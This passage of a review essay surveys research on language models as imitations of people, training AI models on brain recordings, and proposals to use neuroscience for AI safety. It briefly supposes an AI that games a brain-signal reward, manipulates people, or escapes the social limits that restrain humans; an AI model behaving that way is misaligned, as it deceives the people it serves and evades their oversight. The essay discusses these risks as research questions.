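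The economic games are a better test of whether the agents captured how people decide, and the interviews did not help in them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents given demographic information missed people's choices by an average of 0.27, and agents given interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

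### Digital twins of survey respondents

Survey researchers also call these imitations "digital twins", although they contain no brain data. The largest test of them gave much worse results than Park and colleagues' study. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms, and gave the twins the same studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes in all.

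Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale),

so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people, which shows whether those who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
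|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% (0.197 squared) of the differences between people. The twins' averages were about as far from the true averages as those from a survey of eight to ten people would be.

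Park's team had reported much higher correlations in 2024, partly because they correlated the answers across questions for one person at a time. To see how much this matters, suppose four people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same three answers for all of them.

| | Enjoys holidays | Enjoys housework | Enjoys queuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 |
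| Carla | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model, for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model predicts all three averages exactly, and its accuracy by Peng and colleagues' formula is 0.83. Its correlation across questions is at least 0.87 for every person, because everyone prefers holidays to queuing. But it makes the same predictions for everybody, so they don't show whether Ana likes housework more than Ben does, and the correlation across people is undefined.

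The scoring method explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues' revised paper reports a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, estimated by a method that allows for coarse answer scales. How closely the questions relate to the personal data probably matters more. Surveys and interviews about someone's life and views predict their other views well, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tested new situations. The AI model may matter too, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Peng and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have rerun those 19 studies with it, which would be the obvious next step. For now, Peng and colleagues' results are the better guide to how a twin will behave outside the topics it has data on.

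### How the errors differ

If a language model were a rough copy of a human mind, its mistakes should look like human mistakes, and some do. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which players predict an opponent's moves in economic games. Like the human players, it was good at predicting people (64% correct) and poor at predicting a computer program with similar overall statistics (35%).

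In other comparisons, Park and colleagues found systematic differences between the agents and real people. Agents built from demographics varied only 70% as much as people did. Their answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated, at 0.36 on average compared with 0.12 in people. In the five experiments, they exaggerated the effect of the treatment by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys roughly halved each of these distortions. But in the economic games, the agents stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money, whatever the researchers told them about the person.

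Assistant training may contribute to such errors. After learning to predict text, a commercial model is trained further to give helpful, correct and harmless answers, which are not what most people would write. Oh and Gobet cite 2026 work by Binz and colleagues, who found that this later training makes models behave less like people, across model families and sizes. Assistants can still imitate people, however. When Claude Opus 5.5 imitated Park and colleagues' participants, it matched 72.8% of their answers.

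Training on human answers can partly reverse the change. When the team trained a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions, its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and its distortions shrank further. In the economic games, it now contributed too much to the group instead of too little.

The simplest version of the claim has trouble explaining skills that no human author has. Even an exact copy of one writer would know only what that writer knows, but language models can use more languages and cover more subjects than any individual, and the best can now do original research in mathematics. Their breadth is easy to explain because their training text came from a great many people, but ability beyond the best of those people must have another source. Yudkowsky's factoring example shows that predicting text can, in principle,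 require such ability. Developers also reward models directly for solving problems, and skills learned that way owe little to copying anyone. A model could still contain good imitations of people alongside these skills, but "emulation" would then describe only part of what it does.

### One blurred mind or a blend of many

"Low-fidelity emulation" can mean either a copy of one person that has lost detail or a blend of many people. The copy would get the person's main traits right in every setting but make mistakes about the finer points. The blend would seem human but match no particular person, like a portrait made by overlaying thousands of faces. Neither would meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation, which requires the same internal rules as the original. More data about a person would make the copy more accurate, but would only move the blend towards people of a similar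 type.

To help distinguish a blend from an individual, Park and colleagues checked whether an agent's answers agreed more with the person it was imitating or with a generic agent that had no personal information. Agents built from demographics agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time, as a blend would. Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Detailed information therefore moves the model from a blend towards an individual, at least for attitudes. The failures in the economic games and in Peng and colleagues' new studies suggest that the model doesn't get very far.

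Centaur is designed to reproduce the range of strategies found in a population, and it can adjust to one participant only from the choices in that person's transcript. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor its larger successor follows the same person from one experiment to another. A model trained on this data therefore cannot learn how someone's caution in a gambling game relates to their patience or memory, and such connections are much of what distinguishes one person's mind from another's.

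## Training AI on brain recordings: what the experiments found

Language models learn from human behaviour, but researchers can also train AI models partly to match recorded brain activity, a method called brain tuning. They usually aim to improve an image classifier or speech model rather than to copy anyone's brain.

### How brain tuning works

1. Researchers choose an artificial neural network, and recordings of how brains responded to particular images, sounds or text.
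2. They give the network the same material and read the activity of one or more of its internal layers.
3. They calculate a brain loss, which is large when the network's activity fits the recordings badly.
4. They add this to the task loss, which measures the network's errors at its ordinary job, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.

The combined loss is

L = L_task + α × L_brain.

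The weight α sets how strongly the recordings influence training. At 0 they have no effect, and if α is too high, the network matches the recordings better but performs its task worse. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried values from 0 to 32 and found that an image classifier became more resistant to noise as α rose. They used 20 for their main results, which slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

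The task loss and the brain loss are on different scales, so a weight of 20 on the brain loss doesn't make the brain data 20 times as important as the task. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) multiplied a language model's task loss by 0.1 and its brain loss by 10. When they tuned a model towards the brain, the brain loss was minus the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Suppose the task loss is 3 and the correlation is 0.05 (invented numbers). The weighted losses are then 0.3 and −0.5, which are similar in size even though the brain loss has 100 times the weight.

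Training can also find the weights itself. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used

L = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n,

where L_class is the classification loss and L_neural is the brain loss. Each σ estimates how noisy that part of the job is, and the noisier part gets less weight. The logarithms stop training from shrinking the total simply by making both σ values enormous.

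### Mouse and monkey data in vision networks

Random noise that barely affects people can ruin an image classifier's accuracy, and so can adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Li and colleagues hoped that features taken from an animal's visual system would be more robust.

Researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while filming thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Single responses were very noisy, so the researchers fitted a network to predict the neurons' activity and used its predictions as the training target. Using the raw recordings did not produce the same improvement.

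The classifier did not have to predict individual neurons. For each pair of photographs, Li and colleagues calculated how similar the mouse responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how similar the classifier's features were. The brain loss for the pair was

L_brain = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²,

where arctanh is a function that stretches the two ends of the scale. If the similarity is 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network, the loss is (0.693 − 0.203)², or 0.24. Training then makes the network's features for those two photographs more alike.

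With the heaviest noise, the tuned classifier got about 50% of images right and an ordinary one got about 20%. The table shows the median size of the adversarial change needed to fool each classifier, measured in two ways. The first measure is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range, and the second combines the changes to all pixels.

| What the network had to match | Largest change to a pixel | Combined change |
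|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Features of another vision network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data gave the best result, but shuffled data, which lacks the information about which photographs produced similar activity in the mouse's brain, still produced about half of the gain. The gain was also much smaller than that from adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training set. On the first measure, Li and colleagues report 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times the figure for their own method, though adversarial training works less well against kinds of image change that were not in its training set.

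Safarani and colleagues recorded 458 neurons in V1 of two macaques and trained a network to classify images and predict the neurons' responses at the same time. Although it saw no distorted images in training, it beat an ordinary classifier on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion. The gains were mostly on noise, blur and digital distortions, with none on weather effects such as fog. Training the network on shuffled neural responses gave no benefit.

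In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on recordings from six macaques. The recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Networks that matched IT more closely resisted adversarial images better and made mistakes more like people's. These benefits carried over to images of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data, which seriously limits the prospect of transferring a general skill from the brain.

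Results since then have been modest. A 2024 study of training on human EEG reported "limited but consistent gains" in its title. In *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), a small network simultaneously matched recordings from V1, IT and V4, which lies between them. It improved significantly on 4 of 19 distortions with the best of three ways of scoring the match, but on none with the method that earlier work had favoured. Two of the four were fog and frost, so the network did not improve on the same distortions as in Safarani and colleagues' study.

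### Would any other target have done as well?

In machine learning, regularisation means constraining a network so that it doesn't rely on quirks of its training data. Many constraints do this, including some unrelated to brains. To attribute an improvement to brain data, researchers have to show that the recordings help more than a constraint unrelated to brains would.

The robustness that Li and colleagues' networks gained from training on mouse V1 data was real, but it didn't require the mouse data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) compared the mouse similarities from their method with similarities calculated directly from the photographs' pixels, and found a correlation of 0.83. It then replaced the mouse target with a crude rule that set the target close to 1 for two images with a pixel similarity above 0.8, close to −1 for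 a similarity below −0.8, and to 0 otherwise. Networks trained this way were about as robust as the mouse-trained ones against random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack. Neither method helped against a third kind.

Jain and colleagues also cite work from 2020 in which random data with similar statistics to monkey V1 recordings gave comparable benefits. Their own shuffling experiment shows how a control can mislead. With one scoring method, the network was far less robust with shuffled recordings than with real ones, but only because the shuffled data did harm. With the real recordings, it was no more robust than an untuned network. A second method gave the same robustness with real and shuffled data. With the third, VICReg, real data did better on 9 of the 19 distortions, which is better evidence that the brain recordings helped.

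The evidence that the benefit comes from brain-specific information is stronger for later visual areas. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks matched to seven successive areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas were more robust, and matching random or shuffled activity did not produce the gain. A generic constraint would not obviously make robustness rise from early areas to later ones.

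Shao and colleagues also tested whether networks became more robust because they relied on a particular level of detail in images. People recognise objects using a middle band, between coarse patterns and fine detail. The more a network relied on this band, the more robust it was, with a correlation of 0.98. But networks trained directly to rely on it became no more robust, and sometimes less so. Training networks to rely on coarse patterns helped only modestly. A preference for one level of detail therefore doesn't explain most of what the later areas contribute.

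Training a network to match a robust system's responses can make the network more robust. Safarani and colleagues trained one network on distorted images, then trained a second to match the first's responses to clean images only. The second became nearly as robust as the first. Brains are harder to learn from because researchers have far fewer of their responses, and those are noisy. Brain responses may not always be a better training target, either. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) questions whether neurons in monkey IT are any harder to fool than the units of an adversarially trained network.

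### Speech models tuned on brain scans

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva tuned three speech models on fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. Each model received 16 seconds of audio at a time and had to predict the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, with an allowance for the delay in the fMRI signal. The researchers used no task loss and relied on the models' earlier training to preserve their other abilities. They made a separate tuned model for each listener.

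Tuning improved predictions of new scans in the brain's language regions by about 30% for two of the models, but not significantly for the third, Whisper. The team then froze the models and trained simple classifiers on their features to do five tasks, such as recognising a spoken command or the speech sounds in a clip. They tested transcription in two of the models by training the whole network further. Tuning improved performance on every task except recognising emotions, where one model gained slightly and two lost slightly. On the team's tests, a tuned model with 90 million parameters performed nearly as well as a related, untuned model with about 320 million.

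The controls are unusually thorough:

| Training given instead | Result |
|---|---|
| Scans matched to the wrong audio | Worse than no tuning |
| The same audio, without scans | Almost no change |
| Activity of a larger speech model | Generally smaller gains than from scans |
| Activity of the text model Llama 2 | Slightly better than scans on two tasks |

The first two rows rule out extra audio as the cause and show that the scans must belong to the right stories. The last row counts against the idea that brains supply something unique. Using Llama 2 worked better than using scans on the two tasks where brain tuning had helped most, identifying speech sounds and sorting test sentences into three types. Moussa and colleagues argue that a text model could help only by supplying meaning, so the scans must have supplied meaning too. But neither task obviously tests understanding. A safer conclusion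 is that scans contain useful information about language, some of which is also available from text.

Larger models gained less from the same amount of brain data, and the gains also shrank when the team used less of it. Commercial models are far larger than any the team tested, so it is hard to predict what tuning would do for them.

Later work supports the view that tuned models learn something about the brain, not just the quirks of one scanner. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI also improved predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which track activity much faster than fMRI does. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) also concerns how well models predict brain activity, which is separate from whether they perform their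 tasks better.

### Tuning language models towards and away from the brain

Researchers first tuned the text model BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings in 2019. Merlin and Toneva have since also tested making language models worse at predicting brain activity. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of stories.

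To remove brain-related information from a language model, Merlin and Toneva attached a small predictor and trained it to reconstruct brain scans from the model's features. At the same time, they adjusted the rest of the model to make the predictor fail, while continuing to train the model on ordinary text. A control model went through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order. They kept only pairs of models that predicted text about equally well but differed in how well they predicted the brain scans.

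Across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the control models scored higher significantly more often. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it fell just short of significance on one set of scans (P = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other. The tests measure what a simple classifier can extract from a model's features, not how well the model writes.

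The experiment supports a weaker claim than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Activity in language regions depends on the words and grammar a person is reading, so removing everything that predicts this activity will also remove information about words and grammar. Removing whatever predicts another language model's activity might do the same damage.

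The researchers also tuned models to predict real brain scans, and these models beat the controls in every setting. However, the controls were trained to make scrambled scans harder to predict, so the two groups differed in both the scans and the training goal. The original, untuned models are a more practical baseline. The tuned models beat them in most settings but did worse in some, so brain tuning is not yet a dependable way to improve a language model.

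### What a similarity score measures

All of this work depends on scores for how closely a model resembles a brain. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum of the model's features to each neuron or voxel, then correlate the predictions with recordings not used in the fit. Li and colleagues point out that this fitting can compensate for large differences in how a network arranges its features, so they compared similarities between images instead.

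*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine very different vision networks, with 8 to 201 layers, and all of them predicted human inferior temporal (IT) cortex well after training and fitting. A better image classifier is not necessarily a better brain model. According to the title of a 2023 study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* of IT cortex.

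Researchers also disagree about whether robust networks are more brain-like. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, resistance to adversarial attacks was the only measure of robustness or generalisation that predicted how well a network matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which used a different score, found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary ones. Both results can be correct because the two scores measure different things.

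Language models pose a similar problem. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that the layers that best predict brain activity are close to the layers whose own activity varies in the greatest number of independent ways. In one 40-layer model, this number peaked at layer 25, while layer 29 best predicted fMRI recordings and layer 24 best predicted electrode recordings. A layer may therefore predict brain activity well because it has a rich set of abstract features, even if it doesn't process language as a brain does.

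A more demanding test is to use the model to control the brain, as in the inception loops with mice. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard vision network with an adversarially robust version of it. The two predicted the responses of monkey IT neurons to natural images almost equally well. But when the researchers used each network to design images that should raise a neuron's activity by set amounts, the networks differed greatly in how well they controlled the real neurons. A brain-tuned model could likewise get better at predicting neural responses without becoming much more like a brain.

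### Thousands of words against trillions

The *Harry Potter* scans cover at most about 4,800 words, at half a second per word. Meta trained the small Llama model in Merlin and Toneva's study on up to 9 trillion tokens, nearly two billion times as many. The gap is smaller but still large for speech models. The 6.4 hours of stories each person heard equal 0.7% of the audio used to train two of Moussa and colleagues' models, and about 0.001% of the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper.

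Counting words understates how much data a scan contains. Each listener's 11,543 brain images have 30,000 to 50,000 voxels each, for a total of 350 to 580 million numbers. But neighbouring voxels and successive images are very similar, so there is far less independent information. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to record about 22 times as many hours from each volunteer as Moussa and colleagues had, which would show whether the gains keep growing with more data.

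As of 2024, nobody seemed to have trained a vision network simply to imitate neural data at large scale and then tested it on adversarial images, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. The review still ranked adversarial training, with heavy use of altered images, as the most successful defence.

### No measure of honesty or harm avoidance

None of these experiments tested whether brain tuning makes a model more honest or less willing to cause harm. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned language models may be safer, but they tested only linguistic skill. A model that understands speech better could also be better at following harmful instructions. Of the outcomes measured, resistance to adversarial images is the closest to a safety property, but it concerns what a network recognises rather than its goals. The recordings were not designed to capture honesty, since the volunteers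 in the language studies were following stories rather than deciding whether to tell the truth.

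## Could brain data make AI safer before emulation is possible?

Brain tuning has so far improved perception and language skills, but some neuroscientists think brain data could also make AI systems easier to trust and give them better goals. The fullest account of this idea is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues released in November 2024 and later expanded. Their argument depends on five premises:

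1. Humans are a working example of general intelligence with social values, such as a willingness to cooperate.
2. Those properties depend on mechanisms in the brain.
3. Brain data can reveal the mechanisms.
4. Engineers can transfer them to AI systems.
5. This can happen soon enough to matter.

Few neuroscientists would dispute that values depend on the brain, though upbringing and culture matter too. Each of the other premises is open to serious doubt, but some proposals need only a weaker version of the argument. For example, copying human sight to make a vision system harder to fool requires that people see well, but it doesn't depend on how well they behave.

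### Eight proposals

Mineault and colleagues sort safety problems into three kinds, using a scheme DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs. Specification means giving a system the goal its designers intend. Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended. Some proposals aim to simulate a whole mind, which, if it worked, would reproduce all of that mind's safety-relevant properties.

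| Proposal | Data needed | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins of sensory systems | Long recordings of single neurons, including responses to adversarial images | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Brain activity and movement during natural behaviour, and simulated bodies | Simulation of a mind |
| Biophysically detailed models | Connectomes, and measurements of how each type of cell behaves | Simulation of a mind |
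| Cognitive architectures | Human behaviour, and some neural activity, across many tasks | Simulation of a mind, assurance |
| Training AI on brain data | Many hours of recordings per person, ideally during social and moral decisions | Specification, robustness |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Simulated bodies and worlds, with little brain data | Specification |
| Inferring the brain's reward functions | Wiring and activity of reward circuits, and natural behaviour | Specification |
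| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | The AI system's own internal activity | Assurance |

An embodied twin would learn to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together, then control a simulated body. The hope is that only a few possible intelligent systems are safe, and that matching a brain and body would rule out many of the unsafe ones. But when the worm brain walked a fly's body, realistic movement put almost no constraint on the brain controlling it. Matching neural activity as well would be a tighter constraint, but the data is patchy. Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, supply more than 94% of the single-neuron recordings in DANDI, a large public archive.

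A cognitive architecture divides thinking into modules, such as memory and decision-making, that developers can inspect separately. The roadmap proposes three linked models. The first would predict behaviour, much as Centaur does, the second would translate that behaviour into readable programs, and the third would run those programs efficiently.

The evolutionary curriculum, contributed by Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, would train AI agents to move and sense first, then to compete and cooperate, and only later to use language. Zador illustrates the benefit with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices, which has about a million possible paths. Four known waypoints would split it into five searches of 16 paths each, or 80 in total. This saving depends on knowing the right waypoints, and no list exists of the ones evolution passed through.

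Asking people questions usually yields more information than recording their brains. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. In the studies that Mineault and colleagues reviewed, the best speech decoding from electrodes in the brain reached about 13 bits a second, and the best decoding from fMRI reached about 7. Brain data is therefore most promising for things people can't or won't report, such as an intention to deceive. One group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, though it may have had too little data.

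Interpretability research, which tries to work out how an AI system reaches its outputs, needs no brain data and can be applied to models already in use. Researchers find the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron, switch off parts of a network, and amplify internal features to change its behaviour. Anthropic amplified one feature to make a version of Claude that kept steering conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. These methods have parallels in neuroscience, but the roadmap acknowledges that AI researchers may already have absorbed most of what neuroscience has to offer, and that there is more unexplored potential in using AI methods to study the brain.

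### Copying robust perception

Adversarial images that fool a computer vision system rarely fool people, so the brain's visual system presumably uses features that the changes don't disturb. The proposal is to build an accurate digital twin of the brain's visual system, then either study how it achieves this robustness or train other networks to match it. Existing defences require a lot of computing. As of 2024, some of the most robust classifiers of small images had taken about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, and people still did better.

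To estimate how much data a good twin needs, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies and fitted the curve

share of explainable variance = σ(a log t + c).

Here t is the recording time, a and c are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve reaches 80% after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. Electrode sessions last three or four hours at most, so V4 would have to be recorded over several days. These are best-case figures, because the test images generally resembled the training images.

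The curve describes how long it takes to fit one neuron's readout, but the shared core limits how good the result can be. If the core captures only 60% of what a visual area computes, no amount of recording from one neuron will raise predictions of its activity above 60%. In data from mouse V1, the fitted slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. A step up the curve that takes twice as much data for the readout would therefore take about 185 times as much for the core (2 to the power 1.13/0.15). Pooling data from many animals helps, as the mouse twin showed, but the core is still much harder to learn than the readout.

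An accurate twin would not necessarily be robust, because it is an artificial network and could be fooled by images that would not fool the animal. To test whether robustness can pass from one system to another, Mineault and colleagues trained a network to copy a robust artificial network, which stood in for a brain. The table shows how often the copy correctly classified simple adversarial signals when training data was scarcest.

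| Training method | Accuracy on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|
| Copy the robust network's answers | 45% |
| Copy its answers and internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Copying the internal activity clearly helped, but adversarial training did better, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. In a similar experiment with photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and then disappeared as the team added noise of up to 10% to the robust network's activity. Brain recordings are much noisier than that. A twin could help by averaging out the noise, as Li and colleagues did with their model of the mouse cortex.

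Neuroscientists have mostly recorded responses to ordinary images, so the roadmap recommends recording responses to adversarial ones. It also recommends comparing brain-trained networks with the best existing defences, which most studies have not done. It concludes that neural data offers a "rather narrow" direct route to robustness. That seems right, and even complete success would solve only a problem of perception.

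### Inferring what the brain rewards

In reinforcement learning, a reward function sets the reward for each outcome, and a badly chosen one can make a capable system harmful. In one thought experiment, an AI rewarded only for making paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. If researchers knew the brain's reward function, developers could copy its prosocial parts and leave out drives such as aggression.

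The brain does seem to learn partly by reinforcement. Many neurons that release dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the standard model,

δ = r + γV′ − V,

where δ is the error, r is the reward, V is the total reward expected beforehand, and V′ is the reward still expected afterwards. The number γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A researcher who records δ can rearrange the equation to find the reward:

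r = δ + V − γV′.

Suppose a monkey expects 4 units of reward, then drinks some juice and expects nothing more. If its dopamine neurons signal a prediction error of 6, the juice was worth 10 units. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the monkey expected only 1 unit would calculate a value of 7 from the same recording. Researchers therefore can't infer rewards from dopamine recordings without separately estimating what the animal expected. Real dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals change with the animal's internal state.

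Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which can mislead. Someone who keeps smoking may value smoking, or may want to stop and keep failing. Current methods also work best on problems with few possible situations. Mineault and colleagues think that combining these methods with brain recordings could reduce the ambiguity about what people want, but few researchers have tried.

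Researchers can also trace the circuits that calculate reward. The best-understood case is the songbird, which memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its song sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Areas of the bird's cortex compare the song with the memory and send the result to older reward circuits. This shows how a brain can turn a standard learned from others into a reward. An account of human values would have to explain roughly the same thing, although learning to be fair is far more complex than learning to match a song.

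Comparing artificial networks with the brain has not identified the brain's goals. Researchers have trained networks on different tasks to see which one best predicts neural activity, on the theory that the brain is solving a similar task. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. The listeners spoke no German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain shares the network's goal. Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons, barely changed over six years.

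Real reward functions have many parts, and they change with age and circumstances. Some rewards also fade as an animal gets more of them. Even to a thirsty person, water is worth almost nothing after a few glasses. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI with drives like this would lose interest in paper clips before doing much damage. But some human wants don't fade so easily. The roadmap cites a proposal that the brain processes money through the same pathways as food, a reward that never fully saturates. Copying human rewards could also copy the open-ended desires that make some people dangerous.

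### Byrnes's case for mapping the innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks researchers should look for human values below the cortex. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes his view that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software, with innate drives as its reward function. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

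On this view, more than 90% of the brain is a learning system that includes the cortex and cerebellum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or produce language equally well. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering system that sends the learning system rewards and other training signals. Genes largely determine the steering system's circuits. Byrnes wants to find the circuits behind human social instincts and build edited versions of them into AI.

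In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues that it would be safer for neuroscientists to understand the brain's steering system, which calculates reward, before they understand the cortex. Otherwise, developers could build powerful learning systems without knowing how to make them compassionate. Byrnes says nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms now study the brain's learning system, which includes the cortex. They ask how reward changes what an animal has learned, but seldom how the brain calculates the reward.

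Connectomes should help more with the steering system than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, as a trained network's weights do, and gives only indirect evidence about the learning rule. Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as hundreds of specialised circuits, so a wiring map would show much more of how they work. Ideally, the map would come from a human brain, because human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's.

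This is a good argument about which tissue to map first, but wiring may be a poor guide to how these circuits work, because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which Shiu and colleagues' fly model also left out. Byrnes accepts that researchers would also need follow-up experiments, and he would like maps that show neuropeptides and their receptors.

The plan also depends on what future AI looks like. Byrnes says that whatever makes people kind to friends and family could be put into an AI only if its overall design is similar enough to the brain's. Language models have no obvious counterpart to the hypothalamus. Byrnes expects them to stop improving before they can transform the world, so he thinks a more brain-like kind of AI will matter most. Language models' recent original work in mathematics makes that view harder to defend. If they or their successors remain the dominant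 kind of AI, developers may have no way to use a map of human drives.

### Are people a safe model to copy?

People wage wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. The roadmap acknowledges this and proposes copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and cooperation. This answer is reasonable for perception but less convincing for motives, because nobody knows whether the brain's circuits for loyalty can be separated from those for hostility to outsiders.

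People's good behaviour also depends on their circumstances. Most people need the cooperation of others who are about as powerful as they are, and they face punishment if they do serious harm. An AI that could think much faster than people and copy itself would be free of many of these limits. Even an exact copy of a decent person might behave badly in that position, and no one can test this on people beforehand. Brain data would also have to improve on language models, which already learn a good deal about human values from text. This weakens the supporters' argument that the alternative is an AI with no human motives at all.

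Nobody has recorded the circuits for affection, parental care or social approval as thoroughly as those in sensory areas. New recordings could fill that gap in animals, and Mineault and colleagues recommend recording brain activity in people playing games that involve cooperation and ethical choices. In humans, though, the most important circuits lie deep in the brain, where researchers can rarely place electrodes.

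Even a perfect copy of how people represent the world may not include what they care about. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's feelings very well without caring about them. Training an AI with brain signals as a reward would have the same problem. Cameron Berg, who supports using neuroscience in alignment, agrees that an AI could learn to produce the signal without doing what the person wants, and that richer information about people could help it trick them. Researchers could try to copy the brain's reward system instead of its representations, but they would still have to find out what the brain rewards, which is difficult.

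### Capabilities and timing

Better models of the brain might also make AI more powerful. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes a project at the university, led by Andreas Tolias, that trains models of about a billion parameters on neural activity, vision and behaviour. One stated aim is to find brain-inspired designs for "more efficient computer vision", according to Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*. Byrnes worries more about the cortex's learning algorithm and hopes researchers will work it out later, leaving more time for safety research.

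Mineault and colleagues reply that researchers can favour projects that improve safety without adding much capability. The risk that brain data will make AI more capable is also lower than it once was, because developers built today's most capable models without brain recordings. But this suggests that developers have little reason to use brain data for anything, including safety, which is awkward for supporters.

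Time is probably the most serious problem. The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, these rates would multiply electrode recordings by about 2, imaging by about 9 and AI computing by between 64 and 1,000. Companies have already released very capable models, so a method that takes ten years to develop would arrive after many of the important decisions had been made.

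The proposals differ greatly in how soon they could be used. Interpretability methods work on current models, and brain tuning could be applied to those models if it proved useful. According to the roadmap, a coordinated effort could deliver several of its larger projects within seven years, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simple neurons. Even if that effort succeeded, it would not supply a human reward function.

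### Emulation as a safety strategy

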